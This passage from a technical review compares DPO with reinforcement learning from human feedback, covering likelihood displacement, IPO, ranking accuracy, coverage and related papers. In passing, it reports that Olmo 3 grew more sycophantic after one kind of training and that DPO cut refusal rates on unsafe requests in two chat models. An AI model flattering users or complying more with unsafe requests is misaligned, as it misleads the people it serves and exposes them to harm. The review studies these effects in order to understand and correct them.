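Training on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered the model's scores in some subjects, such as history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). AuxDPO improved the scores in both subjects.

A second test measured how often each model gave the better of two answers a higher probability. AuxDPO beat DPO in all 12 combinations of model, benchmark and training data, though IPO beat AuxDPO in one. The largest differences came when the training data and the benchmark didn't match. On RewardBench 2, for example, training the smallest model on UltraFeedback with DPO lowered its accuracy by 8%, while training it with AuxDPO raised its accuracy by 18%.

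These gains are large, but they may not come from correcting the misspecification. A batch of training pairs has far fewer offsets than a language model has parameters, so the gradients of the different answers will normally be linearly independent, and then only offsets of zero satisfy the constraint exactly. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues penalise violations within each batch instead of forbidding them, and add a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. The remaining offsets may partly act as slack that lets the policy fit some labels less closely. Comparing the method with an ordinary regulariser would help to separate the two explanations.

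AuxDPO's advantage was clearest when the researchers trained only the last layer or a small adapter. These tests fit the theory better because a policy with fewer trainable parameters can express fewer rewards. AuxDPO also needs more memory than DPO, taking about 82 GiB rather than 29 GiB on most of the GPUs used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

### The large-β approximation

The general analysis treats implicit rewards as a linear function of parameter changes. This is accurate only near the reference model, so Gopalan and colleagues assume that β is large enough to keep the policy there. They prove that, for any desired accuracy, a large enough β exists, but they don't show how large it must be for a real language model.

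DPO's failure in the three-answer example doesn't depend on this approximation, because the differences between the implicit rewards there are exactly linear in θ. A smaller β makes the outcome more extreme. At β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the same 80% mix of labels gives a θ of about 3. The policy then gives the good answer 95% of the time and the best answer 0.2% of the time.

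The claim that AuxDPO matches two-stage RLHF does depend on this approximation, which is most accurate when training changes the policy least. In the example, AuxDPO's solution is θ = −1/(2β). At β = 10, this is −0.050, close to the exact RLHF solution of −0.053, but the average reward rises only from 2.00 to 2.02. At β = 1, AuxDPO moves θ only half as far as RLHF does. AuxDPO still moves θ in the right direction here, and at β = 0.1 both methods give the best answer more than 99% of the time.

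The analysis also assumes that a single true reward generated all the labels. It proves that DPO can fail under this assumption, but it doesn't measure how far a real language model's implicit rewards are from the reward behind a real dataset.

### Preferences that no reward can express

A more flexible policy would solve the problem in the three-answer example. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that no reward can fit, so a more flexible policy would not solve the problem there.

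Their test relies on the same property as Xing's check of the Chatbot Arena votes, that log-odds cancel around any loop if rewards determine the preferences. With f(1, 2) as the log-odds that annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2, this means:

$$f(1,2) + f(2,3) + f(3,1) = 0$$

Wills and colleagues square this sum and average it over random triples of answers. They call the result the *triangle-curl* and prove that it is zero exactly when some Bradley–Terry reward fits all the preferences.

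In the earlier example of Ana, Bob and Carla, whose majorities form a cycle of colours, each two-to-one majority has log-odds of 0.69, so the sum around the loop is 2.08. The sum can also be large without a cycle. In Xing's example of uneven attention, the majorities give a consistent ranking, yet the sum is 1.99.

The main theorem limits how much higher DPO's loss can be than the lowest loss any predictor could reach. With high probability, this excess is at most the sum of three parts:

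| Source of the excess loss | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| The network can't represent the best-fitting reward | A larger network |
| No reward fits the preferences (triangle-curl divided by 24) | Nothing, while the model relies on reward differences |
| The dataset is finite | More labels, or a simpler network |

When the three colours are compared at random, the triangle-curl is 0.96. The upper bound on the second part is then 0.040, and a separate lower bound is about 0.018. Calculating the second part directly gives 0.038, which is close to the upper bound.

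Two-stage RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model has the same second part, but Nash learning can avoid it.

The first part shrinks very slowly as the network grows if the input has many dimensions. If the theory represents a prompt and its answer as 1,000 numbers, making the product of the network's depth and width a million times larger lowers the bound on this part by only about 5%, even under the most favourable smoothness the theorem allows. The theorem shows that a large enough network removes the error, but it gives no useful estimate of the size required for text. It also assumes a network that can score whole answers freely, whereas a language model has to compute an answer's probability token by token.

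Wills and colleagues convert the bound on the loss into one on *contextual preference accuracy*, which is how often training raises the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other answer's above its value in the reference model. The accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss. For the colours, this bound is 27 percentage points, and the actual shortfall with equal rewards is 11. High accuracy doesn't guarantee better answers either, since the probabilities of both answers can fall while the ratio rises.

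The paper contains no experiments and leaves estimating triangle-curl from real labels to future work. Xing found only a small misfit, at least in the Chatbot Arena votes.

### When a separate reward model helps

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods by average true reward minus the KL penalty. They assume unlimited labels, exact optimisation and annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. The result then depends on what each network can represent:

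| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | Two-stage RLHF does at least as well | Either can win |

The top right cell shows the reverse of the three-answer example. If the reward model is too simple but the policy is not, fitting the reward model first discards information that DPO would have used.

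For the bottom left cell, Shi and colleagues use an example with the same structure as the one above, but with two equally good answers and one bad one. Suppose their rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the dataset includes each pair equally often. DPO leaves θ at 0, because any change that improves the fit for one good answer worsens it for the other. At β = 0.1, two-stage RLHF chooses one of the good answers nearly every time.

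AuxDPO doesn't solve this version. The shared offset accounts for both good answers beating the bad one, so θ stays at 0 for every β. Two-stage RLHF also stays at the reference model when β is a third or more, so assuming a large β hides the difference between the methods.

*Online DPO*, which collects new labels on the policy's own answers during training, doesn't always close this gap. Shi and colleagues prove that it can still do worse than two-stage RLHF when the policy is the limiting factor. However, it can do better than both standard DPO and two-stage RLHF when the policy and the reward model have the same limitations.

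They argue that the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the limiting factor. A reward model only has to judge a finished answer, while a policy has to write the answer one token at a time. The probability it gives the first token must reflect both how good the possible continuations are and how likely the reference model is to write them. Even a simple reward can therefore require a complicated policy.

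The same difference can affect how many labels each method needs. Shi and colleagues construct a task with two-token answers, where the first token's reward depends on only k of its d features. After n labels, a reward model that exploits this has error proportional to k log d / n, while DPO's error is proportional to d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, and ignoring constants, the reward model would need about a fourteenth as many labels as DPO to reach the same error.

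This calculation overstates the advantage of reward models in practice. The faster rate requires a search for the best small set of features, which quickly becomes impractical. The paper's practical alternative has an error guarantee that shrinks only as 1/√n. With roughly d² or more labels, enough for the proven lower limit on DPO's error to apply, that guarantee is weaker than DPO's. Developers also don't usually train reward models to use only a few features.

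Experiments with GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) matched the main predictions. Two-stage RLHF did better than online DPO when the researchers froze half of the policy's layers and used the true reward. Online DPO did better when they trained the whole policy but only the last layers of the reward model. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, a separate reward model also ranked answers better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer.

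Shi and colleagues also attribute DPO's win over PPO in the film-review experiment by Rafailov and colleagues to a weak reward model. That can't be the whole explanation, since DPO also won when PPO had direct access to the true reward.

### When the two methods coincide

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that DPO and reinforcement learning on a learned reward model give the same result with any amount of data if the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can, training finds the optimum, and the policy can represent the solution. They then ask why reinforcement learning still tends to perform better in practice, where the reward model and the policy usually share an architecture.

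*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further condition: the best policy under RLHF must give the answers people prefer more often than the alternatives. It may not do so if the reference model strongly favours the worse answer. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two answers 5% of the time, the reward difference is 2 and β is 1. The best policy then gives the better answer only 28% of the time. DPO's loss can therefore fall while the policy still gives the worse answer more often. But with an unrestricted policy and unlimited labels, two-stage RLHF would also end at 28%, so in this ideal case the problem comes from the objective that the two methods share. The paper's remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds constraints to that objective.

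Swamy and colleagues tested the gap in practice on summaries of Reddit posts. They started the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint, trained both on the same human labels, and updated the policy with the DPO loss in every condition. The offline version learned directly from the human pairs. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new training pair.

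The online version used no additional information from humans, but its win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes. Nearly tripling the number of posts in the online stage barely changed the result, so the gain didn't seem to come just from more training pairs.

Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they could represent complicated ones. Fitting a simple reward first therefore limits the search to policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches through all policies. In support of this, reward models much smaller than the policy were nearly as good as larger ones at picking the best summary from a set of samples.

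The hypothesis predicts that the gap will disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and the results of two experiments were consistent with this. The online stage improved the win rate by at most about one point when the summaries were only two words long. It brought no improvement when the reward was the overlap with a particular human-written summary.

The second experiment is weaker evidence than the first because its reward model may have learned a poor reward. Scoring overlap on a new post requires knowing what a particular person wrote about it. Training against a poor reward would probably not help, no matter how hard the summaries were to write.

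## What DPO does to answer probabilities during training

DPO's guarantees describe the policy at the end of perfect training on unlimited labels. Developers instead take a limited number of gradient steps on a fixed set of pairs, most of which have one label each. During those steps, the loss controls less than its derivation suggests. Write *a* for the log of the winning answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, and *b* for the same quantity for the losing answer. The DPO loss is then

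$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(a-b)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the gap between *a* and *b*, so adding the same number to both leaves it unchanged. Suppose β is 0.1 and the plain answer about the sky won. If training raises *a* from 0 to 10 and lowers *b* from 0 to −10, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. If training instead lowers *a* to −10 and *b* to −30, the loss falls by the same amount, but the winning answer becomes about 22,000 times less likely than before training.

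Probabilities add up to 1, so some other answers must have become more likely. The loss has no term for those answers.

### How the winner can become less likely

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect *likelihood displacement*. The average log-probability of the preferred answers falls along with the loss. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

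The loss allows displacement but doesn't cause it. If every answer had its own adjustable score, a DPO step would raise the winner's score, lower the loser's by the same amount and leave the rest alone, so the winner's probability would always rise. But answers in a neural network share parameters, so a step that widens the gap between two answers' scores also changes the scores of other answers.

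Take a model that has to reply to a question with one word, and an annotator who prefers "No" to "Never". Suppose training can change only how strongly the model leans towards negation, and that "Never" contains two units of negation, "No" one unit and "Yes" minus one. Weakening the leaning by *t* multiplies the three probabilities by e⁻²ᵗ, e⁻ᵗ and eᵗ, before rescaling them to add up to 1:

| t | No | Never | Yes | DPO loss (β = 1) |
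|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 51% | 2% | 47% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 13% | 0.2% | 87% | 0.13 |

The easiest way to separate "No" from "Never" is to move away from negation, which helps "Yes" most of all.

Razin and colleagues found the same thing in real models. They trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked it to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B learned to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39. Since displacement occurred with one prompt and one-token answers, it does not require long answers, large datasets or too little model capacity, which earlier researchers had blamed, and it is a separate problem from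 the limits on what a policy can represent.

DPO had a more serious effect on refusals when Razin and colleagues used it to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. The models already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked refusals as better than other answers. If both answers were refusals, or neither was, a reward model picked the better one. DPO lowered Llama 3 8B's refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the training pair were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal over another.

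Their theory predicts more displacement when the network represents the two answers similarly. To measure this similarity, they sum the network's internal representations across the tokens of each answer, calculate how closely the two sums align, and subtract the squared length of the winner's sum. In groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, the winner's probability always fell more when scores on this measure were higher, and it rose when scores were low. An earlier candidate measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement.

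Training on only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores (after adjusting for length) raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also raised them, but when more were kept, refusal rates fell again. Adding a term that directly rewards the winner's probability also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

### Repairs from 2026

Displacement is still a problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a "critical issue" and suggests that pairs of similar answers may contain useful information even when they are unsuitable for DPO's loss. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also argues against discarding them. Its method, MixDPO (unrelated to Imai and colleagues' method of the same name), trains on easier and harder pairs differently. It did better than two earlier remedies for displacement when used to train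 Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback.

Other remedies change the loss. DPO always pushes the winner up and the loser down with equal strength. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) makes the strength of each push depend only on that answer's own score, so the push against the loser weakens once the loser is unlikely enough. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's derivation with other measures of distance from the reference model.

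Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, keep the DPO loss and penalise changes in the two answers' combined probability:

$$\lambda \left(\log \frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)^2$$

The bars mean that each probability is adjusted for the answer's length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the one-word example, "No" and "Never" start with 90% between them. With λ = 1, the combined loss is lowest when "No" has 65% and "Yes" has 31%. The penalty keeps "Yes" from becoming the most likely answer, but "Yes" still gains probability because the model has only one way to separate the pair.

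Im and colleagues also examined which tokens account for the preferred answer's drop in probability. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the worst-affected token in a typical answer fell by about 10. A drop of that size in a single token is enough to make the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely. This helps explain why DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred answers less likely, because the model may avoid a few particular words and otherwise write much as before.

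For this model, the paper reports relative gains of more than 20% on AlpacaEval 2 and more than 9% on general benchmarks. The new version of DPO also adjusts the original loss for length, so the penalty may not account for all of the gain. The test with SimPO better isolates the penalty's effect, because SimPO already adjusts for length and the penalty was the only change. In that test, the penalty kept the winners' probabilities similar while lowering the losers' much further.

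### Learning from two weak answers

A fall in the winner's probability can also be a good sign. Suppose a model gives a poor answer 30% of the time, a mediocre one 60% and a good one 10%, and the dataset contains only a preference for mediocre over poor. If training adjusts a single feature, quality, and each answer has one more unit of it than the last, raising the log-odds of mediocre over poor by 2 changes the probabilities to 3%, 44% and 54%. The winner becomes less likely because probability moves to the unlabelled good answer. The mathematics is the same as for "No" and "Never", but here the shared feature shifts probability towards a better answer.

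Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Importance of Online Data* that this kind of extrapolation can lead DPO to the best answer even when the data contain only worse ones. This requires answers to share features in a way that matches the true reward. Otherwise, DPO can raise the probability of bad answers.

The "delta learning" hypothesis, from 2025, relies on the same effect. It holds that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two answers even if it can already write better answers than either. Olmo 3 and Instella-MoE were trained on such pairs, which suggests that the pairs are useful in practice. But training reinforces every consistent difference between the stronger and the weaker model's answers, including unintended ones. This may be why Olmo 3 became more sycophantic when trained on delta-learning pairs than when trained on pairs judged by GPT.

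*Jais 2* (2026) reports that DPO also improved instruction following, in both English and Arabic, in a family of Arabic-centred open models. It lists Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among the models that used DPO. Razin and colleagues note DPO's success on general instructions and infer that displacement is often benign in that setting.

### Unanimous labels and the KL penalty

If everyone prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the labels only with an infinite reward difference. The best policy then never gives B, whatever β is. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that the KL penalty therefore weakens as labels get closer to unanimous.

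Small samples make this common. If 80% of people prefer A, three votes will all favour A about half the time, and a single vote is always unanimous. Developers also can't easily tell which single votes are misleading. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) prove that if a label is equally likely beforehand to be correct or flipped, the best possible test for telling which it is will be wrong 12% of the time at a reward difference of 2, even if the true rewards are known.

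Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage RLHF overfits less because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its reward differences finite. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize. In a test with three answers and one label on each pair, DPO trained the model to give the top answer every time, regardless of β.

Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the policy's chance of winning a comparison instead of its reward, still with a KL penalty. Written with the implicit rewards r̂, its loss on a label is proportional to

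$$\Big(\hat r(y^+) - \hat r(y^-) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2$$

This is the cardinal DPO loss of Whitfill and Slocum with the same price, one half, on every pair. When votes are split, the labels pull in opposite directions and the gap settles in between. The table assumes two answers, a reference model that gives each half the time, and β = 1:

| Share preferring A | DPO reward gap | IPO reward gap | A's probability, DPO | A's probability, IPO |
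|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 60% | 52% |
| 88% | 2.0 | 0.38 | 88% | 59% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 0.49 | 99% | 62% |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.50 | 100% | 62% |

The IPO gap never exceeds one half, so developers can always keep the policy near the reference model by raising β. But this limit also means that IPO hardly distinguishes a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

IPO doesn't prevent displacement, because its loss also depends only on the gap. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) made this objection, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too. In the one-word example with β = 0.1, IPO's target is t = 5, where the model outputs "Yes" more than 99.9% of the time.

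IPO's solution also depends on which alternatives developers sample, because IPO scores an answer by its chance of beating them. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) studies this dependence, including what happens when developers repeatedly train on a policy's own output.

Overfitting to unanimous labels is less of a concern in short training runs. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove that after a limited number of training steps, DPO, IPO and a related method can order new pairs almost perfectly even when many labels are wrong. The result requires enough data and preferences that are clearly separated in the network's representations. But Im and Li count a pair as correctly ordered whenever *a* is larger than *b*, so a model with severe displacement could get a perfect score.

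### Ranking the training pairs

A model trained with DPO can still give the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how often several open chat models, some trained with DPO and others with RLHF, gave the preferred answer the higher probability. Most did so less than 60% of the time on common preference datasets. Zephyr 7B, a DPO model, did so 42% of the time on one of them, or 54% after adjusting for length.

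These were mostly validation pairs, so the researchers also trained three models and tracked the training pairs. By the time validation loss was lowest in the run they show in detail, which used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model misranked. It mostly widened the gap between the two answers in pairs already ranked correctly.

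This happens because of the reference model. If it gives the losing answer a log-probability *c* higher than the winning answer's, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the implicit reward gap reaches βc, where the loss is −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1 and a *c* of 1, the loss must fall to 0.64, barely below its starting value of 0.69. But the log-probabilities of long answers often differ by much more. The loss must fall to 0.13 for a *c* of 20, and to 0.007 for a *c* of 50.

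Even perfect training can leave a pair in the wrong order. With an 88% preference, the ideal reward gap is 2, so at β = 0.1 perfect training would correct the order only for pairs with a *c* below 20. Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would give Zephyr a ranking accuracy of about 99% at the median value of β they considered. However, they treated unanimous votes as almost certain preferences, so this ideal is probably too high. Ranking by raw probability also favours short answers. Wills and colleagues instead measure whether training moved the ratio in the right direction, which is closer to what DPO's loss controls.

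### Better rankings, worse answers

Chen and colleagues also had a GPT-4 judge rate their Pythia model's answers at different points in training. At first, the model's win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. As its parameters moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss also kept falling, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the drop in win rate.

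This is *over-optimisation*, in which a model keeps improving on a proxy for quality after quality itself has started to fall. Raheja and Pochhi describe the usual pattern, in which the learned reward keeps rising as the model moves away from the reference model, while the true reward peaks and then declines. DPO has no separate reward model, but it can over-optimise its implicit reward, as Rafailov and colleagues reported in a 2024 follow-up study.

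Later work supports the view that ranking accuracy has only a limited link to answer quality. *AMaPO* (2025) uses ranking accuracy to track training, but treats it as a guide to answer quality only within a certain range of KL divergence. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026), every method for training on ranked lists of answers made the models better at reproducing the target order. But a version of DPO for such lists beat the corresponding base models in 49% to 69% of AlpacaEval comparisons, so at least one of the four models got better at reproducing the order without giving better answers.

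### Answers missing from the data

Displacement and over-optimisation both involve answers that the dataset doesn't contain. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a third of the time each, 88% of annotators prefer A to B, and nobody compares C with anything. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest whenever A is about seven times as likely as B. For A, B and C respectively, probabilities of 88%, 12% and 0% meet this condition, as do 9%, 1% and 90%. If each answer had its own separately adjustable score, gradient training would end at 67%, 9% and 24%. In a real network, C's probability depends on which parameters it shares with A and B.

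Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use a similar example in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* to argue that PPO is safer. Their reference model gives the third answer zero probability, so PPO can't produce it, but a policy that produces it 90% of the time still minimises the DPO loss. The argument fails if the reference model gives the third answer even a tiny probability, because a reward model could then fit the labels while giving that answer a huge reward, and PPO would produce the same bad policy.

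In practice, PPO has an advantage over DPO because it generates answers during training. If an answer C that is missing from the preference data becomes common, it appears in PPO's samples, and the KL penalty pushes its probability back down. DPO never samples C, so its loss doesn't reflect the change. Xu and colleagues tested both methods with small networks on eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's reward model overrated some of the missing answers, but the KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

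The theorem by Song and colleagues on *coverage*, which is how well the dataset represents the answers a policy might give, limits the ratio between a policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. DPO needs this limit to hold for every possible policy, while online reinforcement learning needs it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. Even then, the limit has to be reasonably small, and a small KL divergence doesn't guarantee that. For example, a policy could give an answer 1% of the time when the reference model gives it 22,000 times less often, adding only about 0.1 to the KL divergence.

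They also found a remedy, HyPO, that takes little compute. It trains on the labelled pairs with the DPO loss and samples new answers from the current policy only to apply the KL penalty. In the three-answer example, training with a weak penalty of this kind would produce the policy closest to the reference model among all those that fit the label, which gives 52% to A, 7% to B and 41% to C. HyPO beat DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with a higher win rate and a lower KL divergence, and also did better on general chat benchmarks.

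### DPO against reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues also found that PPO outperformed DPO in every test they ran, from dialogue to competitive programming, with models of up to 34 billion parameters. PPO's performance depended on three choices: using large batches, rescaling the training signal within each batch, and slowly updating the reference model. Some of DPO's early advantage may therefore have come from comparisons with poorly tuned PPO. However, answers to programming tasks can be checked by running them, so PPO's results there may not carry over to training on preference labels.

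DPO did better when Xu and colleagues reduced the mismatch between the model's own answers and those in the dataset. Online DPO does this during training. Swamy and colleagues also improved DPO's results by switching to fresh samples, without changing the loss. Much of the advantage of reinforcement learning therefore seems to come from the source of the answers rather than from PPO itself.

### What a graded label would change

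Binary labels directly cause some of these failures. In the refusal experiment, most pairs contained two refusals, but one still had to be labeled the winner. When Razin and colleagues broke such ties at random, the results were similar, so the harm didn't come from a bad choice of winner. If the labels had recorded ties and the loss had counted each tie as half a vote for each answer, these pairs would have contributed no gradient at the start of training, because the implicit rewards start out equal.

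Graded labels would also help with unanimous votes, because training on a soft label stops widening the reward gap at a finite value, even if the pair has only one label. That value will be wrong if the grade doesn't match the share of people who would have agreed.

Displacement can remain even when the soft label is accurate. If 75% of people prefer "No" to "Never" and developers use that figure as the soft label, the ideal reward gap is 1.1. In the one-word example, the model says "Yes" 52% of the time when it reaches this gap. The soft label limits how far training goes but doesn't change its direction. Adding a comparison between "No" and "Yes" would change the direction, even with a binary label.

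Even if an annotator stated exactly how much better A is than B, the loss would still allow C to have any probability. HyPO uses unlabeled samples to constrain C's probability, but developers would still need someone to compare C with A or B to find out whether C should be more common.
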